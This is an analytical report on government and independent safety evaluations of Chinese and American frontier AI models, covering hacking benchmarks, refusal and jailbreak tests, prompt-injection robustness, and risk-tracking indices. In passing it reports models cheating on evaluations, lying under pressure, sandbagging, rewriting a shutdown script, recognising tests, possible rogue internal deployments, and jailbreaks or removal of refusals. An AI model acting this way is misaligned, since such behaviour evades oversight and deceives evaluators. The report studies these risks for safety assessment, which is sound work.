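| Full compromises in 41 ExploitBench tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
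| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones in ten attempts | 1 | none reported | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Shen (2026) reports the American average on ExploitBench in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* and notes that the models are unnamed. They were probably very new. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had reported scores of 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8, so K3 was much closer to the American models of April and May than to the latest ones. Scores from the two assessments may not be exactly comparable, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the first and 24% in the second.

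K3 scored its 32% entirely on the lower milestones and never reached a full compromise. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that GLM-5.2 didn't either.

K3's one complete run of The Last Ones is more worrying than its average. The testers concluded that K3 is "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. An attacker can also try again after a failure. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Repeated attempts needn't be expensive. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, estimated that one run of GLM-5.2 with the same token limit costs about $46.

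### How uncertain the K3 result is

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%.

The estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is less certain. CAISI used the same method as for V4 Pro, which combines results using item response theory, but for K3 it had only ExploitBench results. The other models' estimates drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking, so K3's has a wider margin of error. The testers attribute their narrow selection to K3's "hosting setup". Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so the testers could not download the model and run all the tests on their own machines.

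A single benchmark can easily make an assessor too confident about which of two models is more capable. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 71% to 66% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges.

UK AISI had intended to test K3 more fully once the weights were public. Moonshot released them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But the August update still based the overall estimate on ExploitBench alone, and the posts UK AISI had listed by late October include no separate later test of K3.

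The simulated network makes an attack look easier than it would usually be, because it has no defenders or defensive software, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route to the goal. But the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt may hold a model back, since UK AISI has found that raising such limits changes the capability it measures. UK AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can inflate a score if testers miss it. Nobody has published an estimate of the net effect for K3.

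### American models with their filters off

The testers ran the American models with system-level safeguards switched off. These are the filters and monitors that a company puts around a model, not the refusals that the model learns in training. With the safeguards on, a low score could mean that the model lacked the skill or that a filter had stopped it. Switching them off makes the scores comparable as measures of what each model can do.

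The scores do not measure how much help a member of the public could get from each model. The American versions on sale have these safeguards, while K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal might get more help from K3 than from a much more capable American model whose filters block the request. How often that would happen depends on how well the American filters work, which the joint assessment did not test.

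### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI had more freedom with GLM-5.2 because Z.ai released it with open weights on 16 June. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers. It checked the set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The table gives CAISI's scores, in per cent, on the hacking and software tests.

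| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (held out) | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75 | 87 | 81 | 90 |

On GPQA-Diamond and the three mathematics competitions, GLM-5.2 came within about four points of all three American models. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's PortBench result does not support that claim, because GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 and slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro.

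UK AISI got a similar result for hacking with its own tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. In a longer simulation called The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and because a model with the hacking skill may still stall in them if it plans badly over long periods.

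Z.ai published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. On these subjects a reader depends on outside tests.

#### Refusals

CAISI used two tests to see whether GLM-5.2 would refuse hacking requests. In the first, it sent the model 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But the model never refused in the second test, which consisted of ten ExploitBench tasks that required it to develop an attack over as many as 300 turns without stating a malicious aim.

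GLM-5.2's safeguards thus seem to respond more to how a request sounds than to what the requested work could do. Any developer would face part of this difficulty, because security professionals also write such attacks to test their own systems.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. The American models were GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus, from 4.6 to 4.8. CAISI left their system-level safeguards on, while GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models ran without any. The test therefore compared American models as offered to the public with Chinese models as someone might run them after downloading them. It does not show how much of the difference comes from the models' training and how much from the filters around the American ones.

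CAISI also scored only whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave wrong information would look as dangerous as one that gave correct information.

#### Hijacking

Hijacking, by contrast, endangers the model's own user. An attacker plants instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent that reads them follows them instead of the user's. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. None ever succeeded against GLM-5.2.

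CAISI then used an automated system that searches for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so the evidence supports little more than CAISI's own wording, "potentially more robust".

Still, the result weakens a claim in Remler's CNAS study, *Red Lines*. The study cites an earlier CAISI finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, and it treats such weaknesses as typical of Chinese AI. Four days after CNAS published it, Z.ai released a model that resisted every public attack CAISI tried.

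### Does the level matter more than the lag?

Remler wants governments to judge Chinese models by their absolute capability rather than their lag. He applies this to cyberattacks and to the use of Chinese AI for surveillance in third countries. He thinks lag figures lead to poor policy because a wide gap encourages complacency while Chinese models become more dangerous, and a narrow gap encourages defeatism without showing which abilities have changed.

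With thresholds, a government could set a goal it can check, such as delaying a particular kind of autonomous hacking in Chinese models until 2028. Remler expects allies to cooperate more readily against a shared danger than in an American race with China, though he accepts that a wider American lead would reduce some risks.

UK AISI makes the best case for the relative view. Defenders get the strongest closed models first, so they have time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download an equally capable model. In July, AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A Chinese model that can attack a weak network is less of a threat if the network's owners have already used a better model to strengthen it.

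This works only if defenders can get the better model and then act on what it finds. One security researcher told Axios he worried that restrictions on the most advanced American systems could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate attacks. The second condition fails wherever an organisation is slow to update its software, which is the situation ExploitBench represents. Defenders can also use open-weight models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face relied on them in July when it fought off an attempted intrusion by OpenAI's models.

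On 8 December 2026, UK AISI published results for Moonshot's next model in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The tests used three new simulated networks, two with stronger defences than The Last Ones and a third that was harder still. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that K3.1 Pro refused nothing. In a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to mean anything. In a harder version, where the model started outside the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did.

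Mythos 5 dates from June, about four and a half months before K3.1 Pro, so the lag had hardly changed since UK AISI's July estimate. A government that tracked only the lag would have missed a large increase in danger. The American models of spring 2026 had made unusually large advances, and those advances had now reached a model that anyone could download.

Neither model could break into the third network, which had no known weaknesses, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did so in every run they completed. UK AISI expects open-weight models to reach that level during 2027. It can make that forecast only because it tracks how far they lag behind. For hacking, then, Remler is right that a model's capability level should decide how seriously a government takes it, but defenders also need to know the lag to plan their work.

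The case for the absolute view is stronger for biological weapons because, even with a better model, defenders cannot protect a population from a new pathogen as quickly as they can patch software. However, the measurements are weaker. Remler cites a virology test on which DeepSeek's R1 scored 39% and human experts averaged 23%, but he concedes that the most rigorous studies of AI and biological weapons leave out Chinese models. R1's score reflects knowledge, and CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured willingness to answer. Neither shows how much a Chinese model would help someone trying to make a weapon, so it is unclear how close any Chinese model is to a dangerous threshold.

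### An assessment within 72 hours

To give governments such information in time, Remler wants the US Department of Commerce to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The department would announce in advance which developers it covers and use a standard set of tests. Classified findings would go to the US government and, where appropriate, to allies within 96 hours. He asks Congress to give CAISI at least $10 million to $20 million a year for this work.

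CAISI was much slower than that with GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) completed the assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and published it on 17 July. An order to publish promptly could have saved most of the nine days between completion and publication without changing the testing. The K3 assessment took only a week, but it covered only hacking and produced the uncertain estimate described above. A 72-hour assessment would probably be even less thorough. Remler accepts this but argues that even a preliminary evaluation is better than companies adopting a model with no independent assessment.

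For open-weight models, though, 72 hours after release may be too late. Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights, CAISI could warn users but could not affect who had the model. Moonshot offered K3 as a service 11 days before the planned release of its weights, and the two institutes published their findings four days before that planned release. An alarming result could still have persuaded Moonshot to delay it. When a developer offers a model as a service first, a rule that tied its deadline to the release of the weights would make better use of the time between the two.

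### What holding the weights adds

A tester who holds a model's weights can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. This matters because scores can depend on the test settings. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Anyone can check CAISI's results by downloading the same weights and changing one setting at a time.

The weights also let testers study a modified version of a model, which is what a determined criminal would use. CAISI instead tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place. It described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs the model can remove those refusals. The high refusal rate for plainly malicious requests is therefore reassuring only about users who don't try to remove them.

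Further training can add abilities as well as remove refusals. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more training. K3 completed one run in ten in July, and K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in the autumn. The July result was therefore not an upper limit on what K3's weights could do after further training, though few outsiders could afford training on Moonshot's scale.

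Even a model that its developer has deliberately weakened may regain dangerous capabilities when others modify it. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training and reported a score of 81.0% on its own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne. Outsiders cannot repeat that comparison, but with the weights they can test whether training the model on the kind of data that was removed restores the skill. UK AISI found in October that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked, but that such retraining might undo its effect.

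Testing the released weights does not measure the effect of filters on a developer's own service. CAISI did not test Z.ai's service and warns that results there could differ, especially for security and safeguards. To measure the filters' effect, a tester has to run the same model with and without them, changing nothing else. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's service, where a filter was active, with the released weights on another company's servers, which had no filter. But the model's reasoning mode was on in the first case and off in the second, so any difference in results could come from either change.

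Testers also can't tell from the weights what a developer intended. If GLM-5.2 helps with exploit development, Z.ai may have overlooked the problem, wanted to serve security professionals, or tried and failed to prevent such help, and the downloaded model would behave the same way in each case.

Remler nevertheless infers developers' intentions from test results. On a benchmark of harmful biology questions, refusal rates fell between releases from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao models. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the fall. Remler takes this as a sign that Chinese developers adjust their safety measures to match published scores. The timing fits his explanation, but it would also fit if the developers learned of the fault from the benchmarks and repaired it in good faith. To decide between the two, an assessor would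 need to know what the companies' own tests found before each release.

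## Tracking risk over time: Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

The tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 each covered one model at one moment. To find out whether a developer's safeguards improve between releases, or whether models in general are becoming more dangerous, someone has to run the same tests on many models over time. Concordia AI began doing this in 2025 with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it called the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

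At launch, the platform covered 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia argued that existing evidence could not show trends. Developers assess their own models without a common standard or outside verification, and outside testers usually examine a model only once.

For each model and each type of risk, Concordia condenses its results into a single number, the Risk Index. This makes models easy to compare, but readers can't tell from the index alone whether a change came from what a model can do or from how well its safeguards work.

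### Capability tests and safety tests

The platform covers four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Loss of control means AI systems acting against people's wishes in ways that people cannot easily stop. The platform uses benchmarks to give models a Capability Score for what they can do and a Safety Score for how well they avoid causing harm. The table lists the benchmarks whose results Concordia highlighted in its first report, for the third quarter of 2025.

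| Benchmark | Type | What it tests | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Capability | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score 88.0, up from 68.9 a year earlier |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Capability | Exploiting software flaws | Top score 91.7, up from 55.4 |
| CyBench | Capability | Capture-the-flag hacking challenges | Top score 40.0, up from 25.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Capability | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
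| LAB-Bench-CloningScenarios | Capability | Planning gene-cloning experiments | Two models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench-SeqQA | Capability | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Top score 71.5, against 79 for humans |
| WMDP-Chem | Capability | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | Slight rise over the year |
| SciKnowEval | Safety | Refusing harmful biology requests | 40% of models refused more than 80% of them |
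| SOSBench-Bio | Safety | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% of them |
| SOSBench-Chem | Safety | Refusing harmful chemistry requests | 30% of models refused more than 80% of them |
| StrongReject | Safety | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Safety | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 |

The capability tests differ considerably in how close they come to real harm. WMDP-Cyber consists of multiple-choice questions about hacking, while in CyBench the model has to break into something. CyBench has only 40 challenges, so the rise from 25.0 to 40.0 means the best model solved 16 instead of 10.

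Safety test results depend on which questions are used. SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio both measure whether a model refuses harmful biology requests, but 40% of the models scored above 80% on SciKnowEval and only 15% did on SOSBench-Bio. On SciKnowEval, 35% of models refused fewer than half of the requests, while on SOSBench-Bio, 35% refused fewer than a fifth. A Safety Score based on only one of these tests would differ greatly depending on which one was chosen.

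### From two scores to one index

The Risk Index combines the two scores, so that greater capability raises it and better safeguards lower it. There are several ways to do this, and they can disagree about which of two models is riskier. The two formulas below illustrate the problem. They are not a statement of how Concordia calculates its own index. If C is capability and S is safety, both on a scale from 0 to 100, one possible index is a product,

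R = C × (100 − S) / 100,

and another is a ratio,

R = C / S.

OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had the top score on LAB-Bench-SeqQA, 71.5. Concordia found that GPT models consistently scored above 80 on jailbreak resistance, so 80 is a cautious value for S. This gives a product of 71.5 × 0.2 = 14.3 and a ratio of 71.5 / 80 = 0.89. A hypothetical weaker model with a capability score of 40 and a safety score of 50 has a product of 20 and a ratio of 0.80, so it is riskier than GPT-5 by the product but less risky by the ratio.

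The formulas are also sensitive to different changes. If a model's refusal rate for harmful requests rises from 98% to 99%, the product falls by half and the ratio hardly changes. If the rate falls from 2% to 1%, the product rises by about 1%, but the ratio doubles even though the model was already answering almost all of them.

Concordia also identifies models that deserve attention without choosing a formula or ranking them. It places a model on what it calls the Risk Pareto Frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. GPT-5 and the imaginary model would both be on the frontier, because one is more capable and the other is less safe. A third model with a capability score of 75 and a safety score of 20 would displace them both.

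In 2025 most models on this frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. A single index would have shown that their risk was higher, but not that the difference came from capability.

### Record levels in 2025

The first report found record Risk Indices in all four domains. Over the previous year, the cumulative maximum rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control.

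A cumulative maximum is the highest value that any model has reached so far, so it never falls, even if a developer later repairs the safeguards of the model that set it. This suits open-weight models, because the riskiest one stays in circulation. But if a closed model set the maximum and its developer has since withdrawn that model, the maximum reflects a risk that is no longer present.

The maximum also tends to rise because more models come out. If developers released equal numbers of models in two successive years, and the second year's models were no different overall, the second year would still have an even chance of producing the maximum. The individual test results are better evidence of a real increase, at least in hacking, where the top score rose substantially on all three benchmarks.

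A 31% higher index also does not mean 31% more danger, because the percentage depends on where the scale starts, as it does with Arena's ratings. The top score on WMDP-Cyber rose by 28%, from 68.9 to 88.0. But each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25, and measured from there the rise is 44%.

### Chinese and American model families

The results for individual model families did not divide neatly by country. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices in every domain throughout the year. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, then fell. Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. Grok, from the American company xAI, was the family with sharp increases in loss of control.

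GPT and Claude had low risk indices because of their safeguards, despite their strong capabilities. GPT-5 had the best score on biological sequences, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the two models that beat experts at planning cloning experiments. The ranking therefore depends on the safeguards working, and someone who could reliably bypass them could get more dangerous help from these models than from many with a higher index.

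Two other assessments fit the result for the American families. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, meaning the lowest risk, on a separate index called the AI Dashboard. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 also fits the result, although CAISI left the American companies' filters on.

Concordia also compared open-weight with proprietary models. The most capable models were mostly proprietary, but overall the two groups had similar levels of capability and safety, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. This comparison matters for China because its developers publish the weights of so many of their models. However, it covers the models only as released, not as someone might modify them.

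### Two updates in 2026

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, published in May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. The improvement in misuse safeguards was a change from 2025, when most models had inadequate biological safeguards and refusal rates for harmful chemistry requests had barely moved in a year.

One possible reason for the split is that refusals are easier to train. A developer can collect dangerous requests and reward the model for refusing them, but it has no equally simple way to train a model to stay honest and controllable. Public scoring may also have helped improve refusal rates. If Remler is right about why Tencent's and ByteDance's rates recovered, trackers such as Concordia's influence the model behavior they measure, and developers will improve fastest on whatever the trackers cover.

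The improvement did not reach every leading model. In UK AISI's hacking tests that December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing.

Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Both headline findings concern models in general, so they do not show whether Chinese or American model families drove the changes.

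Concordia's risk frameworks distinguish yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safety measures, from red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes. Several models past a red line would be an emergency. The "threshold" in the August headline could be either kind of line, or one used only by the platform.

Another weakness of any threshold on a combined index is that a model can cross it either by becoming more capable or by losing safeguards. The developer may be able to repair a model that has lost safeguards, but may have to restrict who can use one that has become more capable.

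### New models or new methods?

The indices rose by between 17% and 50% in the year before the first report. By the following summer they had risen severalfold, an increase so much larger that running stronger models on the same tests probably cannot explain it.

The hacking benchmarks show why. The best 2025 scores on the three tests were 88.0, 91.7 and 40.0, which average 73.2. Perfect scores on all three would raise that average by only 37%. This calculation is rough because the best scores may belong to different models and Concordia may weight the tests differently. But if capability had so little room to rise, the index could have multiplied only if safeguards in the riskiest models had become much worse. In May, however, Concordia had found that misuse safeguards were improving.

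Two explanations seem more likely. Concordia may have compared new scores with old ones calculated differently. Or it may have introduced harder tests and also given them to older models, which would make the comparison fair but still enlarge the multiple. As in CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, a given difference in ability multiplies the success rate on hard tasks but hardly changes it on easy ones. A tracker that replaces easy tests with hard ones will therefore show faster growth even if progress continues at the same pace.

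To separate the two effects, an assessor has to score the old models by the new method. The total rise then splits into two factors:

total rise = (new models by new method ÷ old models by new method) × (old models by new method ÷ old models by old method).

Only the first factor describes a change in the models. Suppose the record was 40 under the old method, and under the new method the same models reach 100 and the newest models reach 200. A chart that joined the two series would show a fivefold rise, but only a doubling would come from the models. Statistical offices have the same problem when they revise a price index, and usually solve it by publishing both versions for an overlapping period.

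Without that overlap, the severalfold rise does not belong on the same chart as the 31% of 2025. The direction of the change is less doubtful, because UK AISI's hacking tests also showed large advances in 2026.

### Does the index track expected harm?

Expected harm depends on how many people try to misuse a model, how likely each is to succeed, and how much damage each success does. Multiplying capability by the weakness of safeguards gives something that resembles the likelihood of success. It would equal that likelihood if C were the chance that the model's help is good enough and 100 − S were the chance that it helps at all, but benchmark scores don't measure either chance. For example, a model that answers 88% of multiple-choice questions about hacking does not give an attacker an 88% chance of breaking in.

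*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia wrote with Z.ai, covers more aspects of risk than the index does. It estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from where people deploy the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how resilient society is. The benchmarks cover what the model can do and, through refusals, part of the deployment setting. The same index score could therefore mean much more harm in a country without well-defended networks than in one with them.

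A persistent attacker weakens the link further. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports results for each model separately. It found that a single jailbreak attempt for help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The rate for Gemini is about four times as high, but if attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would have a 99.7% chance of at least one success against Gemini and a 76% chance against Astra. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can ban a suspicious customer long before the hundredth attempt, although nobody can ban the user of a downloaded model.

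Averages over many attacks can mislead in the same way. A model that fully resisted 25 of StrongReject's 31 jailbreak methods and failed completely against the other six would average 81% resistance, but it would offer no protection from a person who knew one of those six.

The index differs most from expected harm for open-weight models. Under the product formula, a model with a capability score of 70 and a safety score of 90 has an index of 7. If someone removes its refusals, the index becomes 70. Tse and colleagues warn that one person can modify a model this way and share it with many others. Developers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, because further training on harmless data sometimes erodes them.

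For these reasons the framework recommends more cautious thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, whose developers can still restrict access. A tracker that used the same threshold for both would be too lenient towards open Chinese models. However, Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of deliberate misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

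The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* approaches expected harm more directly. Every week, several frontier AI models search the web and estimate the probability of various catastrophes, including biological and cyber disasters. A probability has a clear meaning, unlike an index score of 40. But these forecasts cover the whole world, so they are little help for judging whether Qwen became safer between two releases. Concordia's tests are more useful for that, especially if the scores are read separately.

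### Public questions

The benchmarks in Concordia's first report are public, so developers may have trained on them, which can bias a risk index in either direction. A model that has learned the answers to WMDP-Cyber looks more capable, and therefore riskier, than it is. If a model has learned to refuse the particular requests in SOSBench but not similar ones, its safeguards look too strong and its risk too low.

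This second possibility could explain the improvement Concordia found in early 2026. To rule it out, a tester would have to show that refusal rates also rose on requests developers had never seen. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason.

### Measuring loss of control

Loss-of-control risk increased the most in 2025, and its benchmarks measure the danger least directly. Concordia relies partly on the honesty benchmark MASK, which uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say something else and counts how often it lies. In 2025, only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50.

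Concordia describes honesty as a proxy and an early warning, reasoning that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions, which would make it harder to supervise. That is plausible, but a model may also lie on MASK out of obedience, because the instructions push it to. A low score is a good reason not to trust what the model reports about itself, but it is weak evidence that the model would resist its users.

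Tests of behaviour come closer because they record what a model does when it has the opportunity, though the opportunity is still artificial. Gray Swan gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures how often they cheat to complete them. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Concordia similarly tested whether a DeepSeek model would rewrite its own shutdown script.

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, Fattahi's (2026) summary of the report of the same name, lists among the report's findings that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will receive a Safety Score that is too high. This would make a rising loss-of-control score suspect, but it cannot easily explain the stagnation that Concordia found, because the error would tend to raise scores as models became better at recognising tests.

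The evaluator METR has gone further by working inside the companies. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, such as how they use those models. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing.

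That conclusion depends on which systems the agents can reach and how closely staff watch them, and a question set contains no information about either. All four companies in METR's study are American, so the study does not measure the danger inside Chinese developers, and Concordia's scores for those developers' public models cannot measure it either.

### What a Beijing base makes easier and harder

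Concordia describes itself as a mission-driven, independent social enterprise. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, spoke in that role at a United Nations summit on AI in 2025, according to Acosta in *Governing advanced AI in practice*. Concordia's description of itself does not show who pays for the platform, which anyone judging the platform's independence would want to know.

Concordia may hesitate to publish results that embarrass developers whose cooperation it needs on other projects. It wrote one risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory and another with Z.ai, and three of the eight listed contributors to the second work for Z.ai. Concordia discloses these ties, and outsiders can check its scores for Z.ai's open GLM models by running the public benchmarks themselves.

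The same ties are an advantage of working from Beijing. Concordia can discuss risk management with Chinese developers as a partner, which a US government body such as CAISI could hardly do, and it can present its results at China's main AI conference. It also presents the platform abroad. In January 2026 it did so in Singapore, at an event supported by the country's media and technology regulator, according to SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026*.

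American models are harder to access. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so a tester there needs another way to use the models that matter most for comparison. If American developers restrict access further to prevent distillation, keeping GPT and Claude in the series could become more difficult.

A Chinese organisation also takes a risk when it publishes unflattering findings about Chinese companies. The first report shows no obvious favouritism towards them. Concordia named DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax and Hunyuan as having rising risk indices, and the two model families with consistently low risk were both American. Concordia's four domains also leave out political content, which China's national *anquan* standard includes.

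## Tests run inside China: Shanghai AI Laboratory's published reports and CAICT's anonymous results

Chinese developers publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Outsiders therefore rely heavily on other testers. Two of those in China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, have ties to the state. Shanghai AI Laboratory names the models in its published results, while CAICT has found serious weaknesses in Chinese models but mostly does not say which models have them.

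### Red lines, yellow lines and three zones

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which evaluates 18 models using the risk framework the laboratory had written with Concordia. The framework's yellow lines are early warnings, which the laboratory defines through concrete scenarios that could lead to the unacceptable outcomes beyond the red lines.

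The lines separate three zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone as usual, as long as it keeps monitoring the model. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

The laboratory decides where the lines go by considering where people use the model, who might cause harm with it, and what the model would enable them to do. If the unacceptable outcome is an attack with a pathogen, a scenario for the yellow line might involve a trained biologist who downloads a model without filters and uses it to find out why a lab procedure failed. Benchmarks measure only the model's ability to find the error. Experts judge the rest, so another team could accept every test score and still put the model in a different zone. The laboratory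 calls its boundaries preliminary.

### Seven risk areas in July 2025

Eight of the 18 models came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, nine from American companies and one from the French company Mistral.

| Risk area | What the tests examine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking challenges and complete attacks without human help | All models green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols, hazardous knowledge and refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
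| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure and deliberately doing badly on tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to follow a developer's goal while pursuing another | All models green |
| Self-replication | Copying the model and its software to other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
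| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone |

No model crossed a red line. The laboratory did not assign collusion a zone because it considers collusion a systemic risk, which depends on more than what one model can do.

The laboratory acknowledges that its biological and chemical result is uncertain. The tests show what a model knows and whether it refuses, but the laboratory says it would need detailed threat modelling to conclude more than that. Government testers had the same difficulty with GLM-5.2 a year later.

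Zones can also hide gradual change. The laboratory found that newer models had lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, yet every model stayed in the green zone for cyber offence. A model changes zone only when it crosses a threshold, so the whole field can move closer to the threshold without anyone who reads only the zones noticing.

The report also gives general capability scores for each named model. On GAIA, a test of agent work, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.2, DeepSeek's R1 50.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B 26.1. Qwen3-32B scored 76.7 on a mathematics competition with its reasoning mode on and 33.3 with it off, so a score reported without the mode could be misleading.

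Shanghai AI Laboratory names the models it tests, so readers can look for mistakes in its results. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 34.5 on a set of competitive programming problems, while Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, scored 17.3. The smaller model did worse on nine of the other ten benchmarks, so the programming result may be an error or an effect of the settings. Anyone with the hardware can investigate, because both models are open and the laboratory used public testing software, including UK AISI's Inspect.

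### What changed in version 1.5

The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers five of the seven areas, with no new tests for biological and chemical risks or for collusion.

The update covers much more of the Chinese industry. Eight of its 13 models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8, come from six Chinese developers. This time there is no DeepSeek model. None of the 13 models appeared in the July report, and the laboratory also made several tests harder, so a different result could come from the models or from the tests, as with Concordia's Risk Index.

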